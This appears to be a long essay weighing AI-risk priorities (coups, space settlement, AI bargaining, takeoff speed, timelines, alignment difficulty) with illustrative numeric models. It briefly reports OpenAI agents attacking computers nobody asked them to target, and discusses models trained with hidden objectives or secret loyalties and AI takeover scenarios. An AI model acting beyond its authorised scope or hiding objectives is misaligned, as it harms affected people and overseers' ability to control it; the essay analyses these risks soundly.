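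The UN's three earlier conferences of this kind, in 1968, 1982 and 1999, produced recommendations and programmes of cooperation, not treaties, so expectations should be modest. Forethought planned to work with Toby Ord and outside experts in 2026 to find out what strategy and policy work on space would be worth doing. That is a reasonable first step, but it is late if the aim is to influence a meeting in 2027. If a temporary ban on settling other stars is not on the agenda by then, that will count against the view that the talks are a rare opportunity for this sort of work.

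### Bargaining between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small research group that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, worries about what happens when powerful AI systems bargain with each other, a problem even further from current policy. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each commit a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may make the commitment, and then neither can back down.

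The group's remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two sides have 100 units to divide, and a fight over incompatible demands would leave each with 10. They could agree beforehand to skip the fight and take 25 each if their demands clash, and in all other respects to bargain as they would have without the agreement. Both then do better if there is a clash and no worse if there isn't, and they don't need to agree on what a fair division would be. But if a clash is less damaging, each side may be tempted to demand more, and the improvement is safe only if something prevents that.

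Capable AI systems will probably be better than people at making such agreements, which would normally be a reason to leave the problem to them. DiGiovanni (2026) accepts this in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* but argues that early decisions could prevent AI systems from making these agreements later. For example, somebody might make a commitment that is incompatible with a later agreement. The order of commitments could also matter. An AI might adopt a surrogate goal, which is a new aim intended to make anyone who threatens the AI target something harmless. Others might accept this only if the AI did it before making any other bargaining commitment.

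The logic holds together, but it concerns systems that don't exist yet, and nobody knows how likely such a lock-out is. The outputs so far are modest, and no company has publicly adopted any of the proposals. In late 2025 the group was seeking $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026 and promised to turn its proposals into concrete requests to AI companies (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, 2025). *Summer Update 2026* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) lists eight summer fellows, only one of whom was working on safe Pareto improvements. In November 2026 DiGiovanni still thought inattention at the AI companies could make both kinds of lock-out worse.

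The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to build evaluations and datasets, which could soon show whether today's models already tend to make commitments that would rule out a later agreement. If they rarely do, or if they drop such commitments once someone explains the alternative, the case for working on this problem now becomes much weaker.

### Why alignment research gets quicker answers

Alignment researchers can often run that kind of test in weeks. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The researchers learned from this one experiment that their methods could work and what sort of access an auditor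 needs.

Alignment researchers can run quick experiments, whereas nobody can stage a series of constitutional crises and compare the outcomes. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, because alignment researchers get answers only to a substitute for the question they care about. An experiment on a model with a planted objective doesn't show that the same methods would catch a superintelligence that had learned to hide its aims.

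Some non-alignment work can use the same methods. A secret loyalty is a kind of hidden objective, so researchers can plant one in a model and see whether auditors find it. Forethought planned to support technical research on detecting such loyalties. Developers could also test how a model responds to Davidson's scenario of the general and his memorandum. But one reader of Davidson's paper pointed out that a model might behave well in every ordinary test and still fail when the legal authorities themselves are lying to it, and developers might not discover this until the crisis.

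### How much can we learn in two years?

A lack of results is stronger evidence that work is useless in some fields than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that useful work on space law has a 5% chance of changing a UN decision within two years, while useless work has none. If you initially thought a project was equally likely to be useful or useless, two years without a change should lower your estimate that it was useful only from 50% to about 49%.

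Company rules can change in months, so we learn more from them. Suppose useful work on coups had a 60% chance of being followed by a rule like Anthropic's, and there was a 20% chance of such a rule even if the work had no influence. Seeing the rule should then raise your estimate that the work was useful from 50% to 75%. If you think Anthropic was 50% likely to write the rule anyway, the estimate rises only to about 55%. Most of the disagreement about what Forethought achieved is about how likely Anthropic was to write the rule anyway, which outsiders can't observe.

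The available evidence is also skewed in the field's favour, because much of it comes from organisations describing their own achievements to donors, who are unlikely to hear about advice that a company ignored. But it may also miss some successes, since a company that quietly changed its plans after a private conversation might never say so.

Even so, the outcomes fit a pattern in which a single company could act alone without giving up much, and already employed people who cared about the problem. That is evidence against the view that nothing can be done in time. But a company can also reverse such changes on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries would be much harder to undo, but it needs several governments to agree. The five cases don't show whether a few dozen researchers can bring that about, or whether a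 model told never to help with a coup would refuse if a general actually asked it to.

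## How does takeoff speed change the answer?

Governments would need years to agree to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries. Whether they have that long depends on takeoff speed. AI's abilities can change at a very different speed from the world around it.

### Fast for AI or fast for the world?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The research group AI Impacts lists these definitions alongside one from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an economic boom, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

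Christiano expects a slow takeoff. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the dispute is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then. If so, governments will get a warning they can hardly overlook.

However, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can improve steadily and still transform the economy suddenly. Suppose AI makes up a ten-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then grows by about 3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 11% in the third and 78% in the fourth. A finance minister who watched only the growth figures would have about a year's notice. An AI takeover could also happen before growth rose noticeably.

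Which speed matters depends on the problem. Someone who wants to use AI to seize a country needs capable AI and access to it, but doesn't need a booming economy. Settling other star systems takes an enormous amount of industry, so it depends much more on how fast industry grows. A takeoff could therefore leave lawmakers too little time to guard against coups but plenty of time to prepare for space settlement.

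### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse link the two speeds. They begin with three trends, which they measured in early 2025, and estimate how far each could continue over the following decade.

| Input | Growth per year | Further growth possible in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5 times | 10,000 times |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 times | 1,000 times |
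| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |

Better training makes it cheaper to run a model of any given ability. In late 2022, processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) with GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a better model did it for about four cents. If costs keep falling at that rate, the number of AI researchers that the same computers could run would grow about tenfold each year. Companies also keep adding computers, so MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year, and total research effort almost as fast once AI does most of it.

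The trends will slow as companies run short of electricity and chips, but multiplying the figures in the last column still gives a hundred-billion-fold increase over the decade, or just over tenfold a year. Some of that growth will come before AI catches up with human researchers, which is a reason to prefer the fivefold annual rate in their conservative scenario. But they think a century of progress requires only a 600-fold increase in research effort, which is 1.9-fold a year for ten years. Allowing for slow experiments raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still only 2.5-fold a year.

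None of this requires AI to speed up the improvement of its own software. Many inventions help their inventors a little without setting off an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful office photocopier, in 1959, which saved researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, trips to the library, but the effect soon died out. Progress in AI software would sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance, many times in a row. They think there is about an even chance of this. If it happened, the average growth rate would be closer to fortyfold a year.

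The weakest step is from research effort to changes in the world, because more effort doesn't shorten some delays. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, extra researchers can't finish it sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development or particle physics. New technology also takes time to spread. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

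The argument is therefore much stronger for software than for the economy as a whole. Persuasion and cyberattacks could advance by a century's worth of progress in the same period that medicine advances by twenty years' worth. In that case, preparing for dangers that depend mostly on software is more urgent than preparing for those that need factories.

### Does a faster takeoff favour alignment?

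A faster takeoff gives parliaments and courts less time to respond, so more depends on what people have done beforehand. It also shortens the time between AI becoming good enough to advise on a problem and the problem arriving. Both effects strengthen the case for starting early on problems other than alignment.

But a faster takeoff also makes AI takeover more likely, because developers have less time to study each model before they use it to build the next. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand and control it. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet.

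A faster takeoff can therefore raise the weight of both kinds of work, and the best split depends on which rises more. In the invented example from the first section, the next person was worth 0.10 in alignment and 0.15 on the other problem. If a fast takeoff doubled alignment's weight and raised the other problem's by half, the values would become 0.20 and 0.225, so the next person would still be worth slightly more on the other problem. If only alignment's weight doubled, the next person would be worth more in alignment, by 0.20 to 0.15.

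In a slow takeoff, more people will notice the other problems and start working on them. If the smaller field grew from 40 people to 400 while alignment grew from 1,000 to 2,000, the original weights would give 0.05 for the next person in alignment and 0.015 for the next person on the other problem. Someone who expects this should worry less that nobody else will do the work.

But a slow takeoff also makes each project more likely to succeed. A government can try a rule, discover that companies avoid it, and write a better one. A young researcher has time to become one of the experienced supervisors the field lacks. Still, a long warning doesn't guarantee a response. Governments had decades of warning about climate change, and many did little for most of that time. I expect early recruits to be most useful in a slow takeoff if they train others, and in a fast one if they finish something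 others can use without them.

### An agreement that takes five years

Suppose an international agreement takes five years to negotiate and must be in place before governments face some decision about AI. If the danger becomes obvious to everyone only one year before that decision, negotiators must start four years before it becomes obvious. If it becomes obvious eight years before the decision, they can wait another three years before starting.

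AI might speed up the negotiations by drafting compromises or checking how an inspection scheme could fail. If it cut the time needed from five years to two and a half, negotiators with one year of warning could start a year and a half before the warning. But if useful AI help became available only when the warning came, they could do two years' worth of work in the final year and would have to start three years before the warning to do the rest at the old pace.

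| | One year of warning | Eight years of warning |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | Start 4 years before the warning | Start 3 years after the warning |
| AI halves the whole negotiation | Start 1.5 years before | Start 5.5 years after |
| AI helps only after the warning | Start 3 years before | Start 5.5 years after |

In the last row, AI lets the negotiators start two and a half years later if the takeoff is slow, but only one year later if it is fast. AI help that arrives at the same time as the problem is therefore least useful when time is shortest. Even assuming that AI halves the time may be optimistic, because it can't bring forward an election or make a suspicious rival trust an inspector.

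Nobody knows in advance how much warning there will be. Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 if people wrote it after the warning, but only 60 if they wrote it before, because they would have to guess what the danger will look like. If they start early and can't revise the agreement, they get 60 whether the warning is long or short. If they wait, they get 100 with a long warning and nothing with a short one, so starting early is better only if the chance of a short warning is above 40%.

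If they can revise the agreement later, they lose much less by starting early. They get 60 after a short warning and can still reach 100 after a long one. The benefit over waiting is 60 times the chance of a short warning, so at a 15% chance it is 9 units, minus the effort the early work takes. An early agreement should therefore be easy to amend, at least in the parts that depend on guesses about technology.

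Few governments will open talks four years before a danger becomes obvious. But specialists can do some of the five years' work without them, by drafting text, testing ways to inspect data centres and learning what each side would refuse.

### How fast is AI moving in 2026?

In pretraining, companies train a language model to predict huge amounts of text. They later use rewards to teach it to reason and carry out tasks. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards and accepted that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

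METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, analysed the data two days later. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

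The steep part of this curve looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, but it could also be mostly OpenAI catching up after about two years of trouble scaling up its pretraining. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the company may have fixed the problem early in 2026 and then benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and from computing power it had not been using. If so, the curve should flatten as OpenAI uses up that backlog.

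The measure also has problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress between the two models came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't capture. The same post reports Toby Ord's concern that the bend may come from the way OpenAI measured loss, though it expresses doubt about this. Two broader indices of AI ability show no matching bend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR has hypothesized that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use longer output.

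More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent three months and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites this and Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important problems. In both fields, AI can make many attempts at a well-defined task and check which ones work.

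AI systems don't speed up research in proportion to their output. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimates from this that coding agents had made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

Even the twofold acceleration at Anthropic may have another cause. In a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist replied to METR that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and its coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same training method later. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also found faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models, but no speedup on a test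 that gave models no outside tools and only five attempts at writing working code.

The evidence for an acceleration in AI research is stronger than the evidence for a loop that will keep accelerating. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes roughly this distinction. He doubts that AI could keep speeding up its own development through many large improvements with a fixed stock of computers and data. He puts the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10% to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

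One reason for doubt is that some new algorithms help only in very large training runs. With a fixed stock of computers, researchers couldn't keep moving to larger runs, so past progress may overstate what they could achieve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks it matters little. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that their computer stocks grow too little in that time to distort the result much. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

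Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less about what to do than you would expect from these numbers. If we treat their estimates as the chance of a short warning in the example above, an early agreement that people can revise is worth 6 to 12 units to Erdil and more than 30 to Kokotajlo. Both should support it if it requires 5 units.

### Could people change the speed?

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing AI progress in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies and governments in democracies would agree on limits, and those governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He also wants time for public debate about how society should use AI.

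He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason for alignment researchers to prefer extra time late in the process. It applies less to people drafting a treaty, who can do much of their work before the dangerous models exist.

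In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Meanwhile, Anthropic will wait 14 days even if its competitors do not.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If we are six model generations away from losing control, waiting 14 days for each gives us 84 more days, and that assumes nobody makes any progress during the waits. Häggström wants companies to stop, whether or not their rivals do. Amodei had already argued that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

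If there are six generations, as Häggström assumes, the legal waits would add 12 to 18 months. In the example with one year of warning, negotiators could then start two and a half to three years before the warning instead of four. The 84 days would let them delay the four-year start by less than three months. Either slowdown would make preparation easier, but negotiators would still have to start years before the warning.

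Any legal limit must also be based on something measurable. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomed the idea but cautioned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't capture the later, reward-based stage of training. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A company that reached the limit could put more effort into reward-based training, which has alignment problems of its own, or look for better training methods to use once the limit rose.

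That last possibility is part of the argument for a very different policy, starting the takeoff earlier so that its fastest part is less abrupt. If companies delay AI research but keep buying computers at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse measured, after two years they will have about six times as much computing power for running models. AI could then improve much faster once the delay ends. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's sudden progress in 2026 is a small example of this. Starting while computers are scarce might spread the same progress over more years and give people more warning.

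Starting earlier uses up time that people could have spent preparing. Suppose it brings the warning forward by two years and lengthens the gap between warning and decision by one. The decision then comes a year sooner, which is worse for anyone already preparing and better only for institutions that would have done nothing until the warning came. Starting earlier also fails if it attracts more investment and companies buy computers even faster. A slowdown that limited new computers as well as training would avoid that build-up without giving up the early years, but governments would have to agree to it first.

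## How do timelines change the answer?

A two-year takeoff could begin in 2027 or in 2045. Timelines determine how much people can finish before the first clear warning, and takeoff speed determines how long they have between that warning and the decisions that follow. In the earlier example with one year of warning, negotiators had to start four years before the warning came, which is possible only if the warning is still at least four years away.

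In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that a later takeoff will probably be slower. If AI is hard to improve, it will take longer both to reach human ability and to move beyond it. AI will also probably learn to improve software before it can speed up the building of chip factories, and better software can lead to further improvements much faster than new factories can. People who have little time to prepare for takeoff will therefore also tend to have little time to react once it starts.

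### A five-year project or a one-year project?

Suppose a donor can spend the same money on a one-year project that would do 60 units of good or a five-year project that would do 100, and that neither does any good unless it finishes before AGI. If there is a 4% chance of AGI within one year and a 20% chance within five, the one-year project is worth 0.96 × 60 = 57.6 and the five-year project 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the chances are 20% and 60%, the one-year project is worth 48 and the five-year project 40, so the donor should choose the one-year project.

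The five-year project has to be 1.2 times as good as the quick one to deserve the money in the first case, and twice as good in the second. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real impact. In March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value. Since a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, a 20% discount may not change the choice. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time.

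Treating AGI as an absolute deadline makes sense for much of alignment, because a method for controlling AI is useless after a takeover. Many other projects would still have some value if they finished late. A lawyer who is still learning about AI when AGI arrives can start advising a government anyway. If the five-year project does 25 units of good even when it finishes after AGI arrives, it is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 25 = 55 in the second case, and the donor should choose it after all. But some deadlines come before AGI, since weaker AI might help someone seize a country.

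### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI", AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can, before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, but his definition requires human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

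Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows AI development.

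The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that a five-year project starting now would finish before the forecast event. Most entries are only bounds, because few forecasters give a probability that the event will happen by the end of 2031.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast | Chance the project finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | At most 67% |
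| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | At most 35% |
| Kokotajlo, November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Under 50% |
| Hassabis | Human-level thinking across a broad range | Two to three years | Probably under 50% |
| Patel, November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Probably under 50% |
| Erdil, November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | At most 80% |
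| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 | Over 50% |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | About 20% within five years; median 2038 | About 80% |

Legg's figure looks the least favorable to long projects, but the deadline that matters may come later than minimal AGI. An AI that can do what most people can do might still be unable to overthrow a government or settle another star system.

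These forecasts can also change before a five-year project is finished. In March, Ord calculated from Kokotajlo's published forecast a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of the current US presidential term. By November, Kokotajlo thought something very similar was more likely than not by about the same date. The March forecast also included a 10% chance that reaching that level would take more than 25 years. Ord thinks everyone should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates, because informed people disagree so much and the evidence can't settle the matter.

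Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated AI progress over 18 months. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is off by the same factor, the actual time would be two to nine years, and a five-year project might or might not finish in time.

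### Which arrival date should people plan for?

People working on existential risk were asking when to do different kinds of work long before these forecasts. In 2014, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the further ahead we look, the harder it is to tell what work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find that developers build another kind, or would have done the same work themselves. He thought it plausible that specific research done decades too early would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

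Other work is more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner saves more effort. Skills learned early are useful for longer, and people recruited early have more time to bring in others. Some research has to be done in stages, so adding people at the end can't replace an early start. Ord therefore recommended choosing a direction and building the field first, and leaving most of the detailed research until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or persuades other academics to take it seriously.

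This advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. Even at 25%, one recruit would take more than 20 years to become a hundred and would become only about three in five years, so recruiting is much less attractive if AGI is five years away.

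Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for planning for AI to arrive early, even if that is unlikely. If AI comes late, many other people will have time to work on the problem. If it comes soon, only people working now can help, and each of them makes more difference because returns diminish as more people join.

He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years, using the median estimates of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they also thought present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable.

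Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that present work attracts more work later, in proportion to what people have already done. Extra work now then increases the total by the same percentage whenever AI arrives, so the percentage no longer shrinks if AI arrives late. The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival. This put the value of work on early arrival at 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times that of work on late arrival, making work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two models and weakly favoured more work on early arrival.

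Early arrival now looks far more likely than it did to his colleagues. His early period ends in 2035, before the median dates of Ord and Erdil but after those of most others in the table. If we treat early and late arrival as equally likely and keep his other estimates, early arrival wins by 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second. The other estimates are also out of date, but they would have to change a lot to reverse both results.

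### Was this theory only about alignment?

The argument for focusing on early AI arrival doesn't depend on the problem being alignment. It requires that more people will work on the problem later, that returns diminish, and that a solution is needed by the time AI arrives. Ord wrote about existential risks in general, but Cotton-Barratt used AI safety as his main example, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which also argues for spending more now, is about safety funding.

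Coups fit these conditions well, but the division of other star systems fits badly because its deadline may come long after AGI. Nearsightedness is also a serious problem for work on digital minds, since nobody knows what such minds will be like.

The second model probably fits small fields better than it fits alignment. Thousands of graduates are coming through alignment's training programmes, so the field will grow whatever one newcomer does. In a field of 40 people, someone who starts an institute may determine how many people work there in ten years. This strengthens the case for building the smaller fields, as long as they have ten years to grow.

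Some people have argued for putting alignment first because AI might arrive early. A 2018 post, *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, quotes Cotton-Barratt and recommends technical solutions over political or social ones. It calls the question of whose values to put into AI an "enticing distraction" if we expect alignment to remain unsolved. The post acknowledges that Cotton-Barratt's paper is largely neutral between early and late arrival. Its preference for technical work rests on other beliefs, mainly that alignment is hard, that it largely determines whether AI goes well, and that people are better at solving technical problems. One reader replied that the world seemed to have managed nuclear war better than any other existential risk, mostly through international relations, though others wondered whether we had just been lucky.

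### Does broad preparation pay only if AGI is late?

Dickens doubts that research will solve non-alignment problems in time, and this doubt is strongest if AGI is near. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he asks people who write research agendas on these problems to explain what should happen if timelines are short. That is a fair request, and people whose plans need 15 years should say so.

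MacAskill replied to this kind of objection in October 2025, when he urged effective altruists to take up more of these problems. He accepted that the work is less valuable if AGI is only about three years away, but said it still does some good then and more if AGI comes later or takeoff is slower. He also doubted that people have the most influence when AGI comes very soon, because a movement with more time can grow and learn what works. Another reason was that a very early arrival of AGI would probably be chaotic, so a world that avoided takeover might still go badly wrong in other ways.

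He thought the argument was especially strong for students. A 20-year-old typically needs about three years to start contributing to alignment, so someone who joined a student group in 2025 would start contributing around 2028. If AGI comes before then, they will be too late to help align it, but some of the other problems will still need work.

Forethought's later paper makes this reply more precise. Improving a future without takeover does good only if we avoid takeover. MacAskill and Taylor think we are more likely to avoid it if AGI comes late. If the chance of avoiding it is 60% when AI research is fully automated by 2027 and 90% when that takes until 2045, the same improvement is worth 1.5 times as much in the later case. They conclude that the most effective work is probably preventing takeover if full automation is two to ten years away, and improving futures without takeover if it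 is more than ten years away.

By design, this comparison leaves out how likely each date is. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2045, the 1.5-fold advantage disappears, and Kokotajlo probably thinks 2027 is far more than twice as likely. The authors also expect people with contacts at today's leading AI companies to lose influence over time, as governments, China or new companies take the lead. They are unsure whether improving the future will become easier or harder.

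Their estimates contain a better answer to the objection. Taylor estimates that if the US gains a decisive lead in AI, the risk of a coup there is about 22% if full automation comes by 2027, 10% if it comes by 2035 and 7% if it comes by 2045. These are rough guesses, and the authors warn that they might have given different numbers on another day. But if she is even roughly right, short timelines make one of the main non-alignment problems worse. Some of the work on that problem can also be done quickly.

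### What can people finish in time?

Within months, a company can write a rule for how its AI behaves, such as Anthropic's rule against helping with coups. It can change product defaults even faster, for example by making an assistant tell users how sure it is or a government version log sensitive orders. Tests for secret loyalties may take only weeks.

Treaties, new institutions and the training of experts usually take years. Ord also lists founding a research field, completing a PhD and rising through a large organisation as slow work. Short timelines weaken the case for slow alignment projects too, such as a programme that turns undergraduates into alignment researchers. They favour quick work on both alignment and other problems. Within non-alignment work, they favour work on rules against coups over work on a theory of property in space.

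Quick work can also go out of date. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies may be different ones, China may make better chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. A rule at one of today's companies might then matter little. A funder can reduce both risks by choosing slow projects that produce something useful each year. For example, an institute that trains treaty experts could have its first students draft model rules for companies, which would be useful even if AGI arrived before they graduated.

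People also differ in what they can do quickly. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI developers and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. An engineer at an AI company might get a default changed this winter. A 16-year-old who wants to negotiate treaties can do little about AGI in 2027, so they lose little by preparing for 2040.

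## How does the difficulty of alignment change the answer?

People who agree about timelines and takeoff speed can still disagree about how hard alignment is. That difficulty has two parts: how likely an AI takeover is with the present amount of research, and how much that likelihood would fall with more research. A harder problem therefore doesn't always warrant more effort. If takeover is almost certain and research can't change that, the next researcher would do more good elsewhere.

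### A simple model

Let *S* be the chance that we avoid an AI takeover, and suppose that

*S* = *a*^*k* / (*a*^*k* + *D*)

Here *a* is alignment effort as a multiple of today's level, *D* is the difficulty of the problem, and *k* is how strongly the result responds to effort. The formula implies that the odds of avoiding takeover, meaning the chance of avoiding it divided by the chance of suffering it, are *a*^*k*/*D*. Doubling the difficulty therefore halves the odds, while doubling the effort multiplies them by 2^*k*, which is a 23% improvement if *k* is 0.3 but only 1.4% if *k* is 0.02.

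A 1% rise in effort raises *S* by about *k*(1 − *S*)%. This follows from ln *S* = *k* ln *a* − ln(*a*^*k* + *D*), whose derivative with respect to ln *a* is *k* − *kS*, or *k*(1 − *S*).

| Case | *D* | *k* | *S* now | *S* with twice the effort | Rise in *S* from 1% more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 0.11 | 0.3 | 90% | 91.7% | 0.03% |
| In the balance | 1 | 0.3 | 50% | 55.2% | 0.15% |
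| Hard but responsive | 9 | 0.3 | 10% | 12.0% | 0.27% |
| Hopeless | 9 | 0.02 | 10% | 10.1% | 0.018% |

The last column gives percentages of *S*, not percentage points, because the value of the future is *S* × *F*, which makes percentages the better guide to dividing effort. In percentage points, 1% more effort adds most when the outcome is in the balance (0.075), and it adds the same smaller amount (0.027) when alignment is nearly solved as when it is hard but responsive. But making surviving futures better is worth only a ninth as much when *S* is 10% as when it is 90%, because those futures are much less likely to come about. Compared with that work, alignment research is therefore nine times as valuable when alignment is hard but responsive as when it is nearly solved.

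Extra alignment research does little if the problem is nearly solved and even less if it is hopeless, so in either case the next researcher should work on something else. Someone who thinks alignment is very easy might choose the rights of digital minds, while someone who thinks it is hopeless would do better to work on stopping companies from building superintelligence at all.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *k*. Even with *k* at 0.3, raising *S* from 10% to 50% would take about 1,500 times the present effort, which is far more than people could supply, though AI might. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in a decade. If alignment effort grew as much, *S* would rise from 10% to 93% with *k* at 0.3, but only to 13% with *k* at 0.02. The 93% figure assumes that *D* stays the same while AI builds ever more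 capable systems, and that the AIs doing the research do their best.

### Who thinks what?

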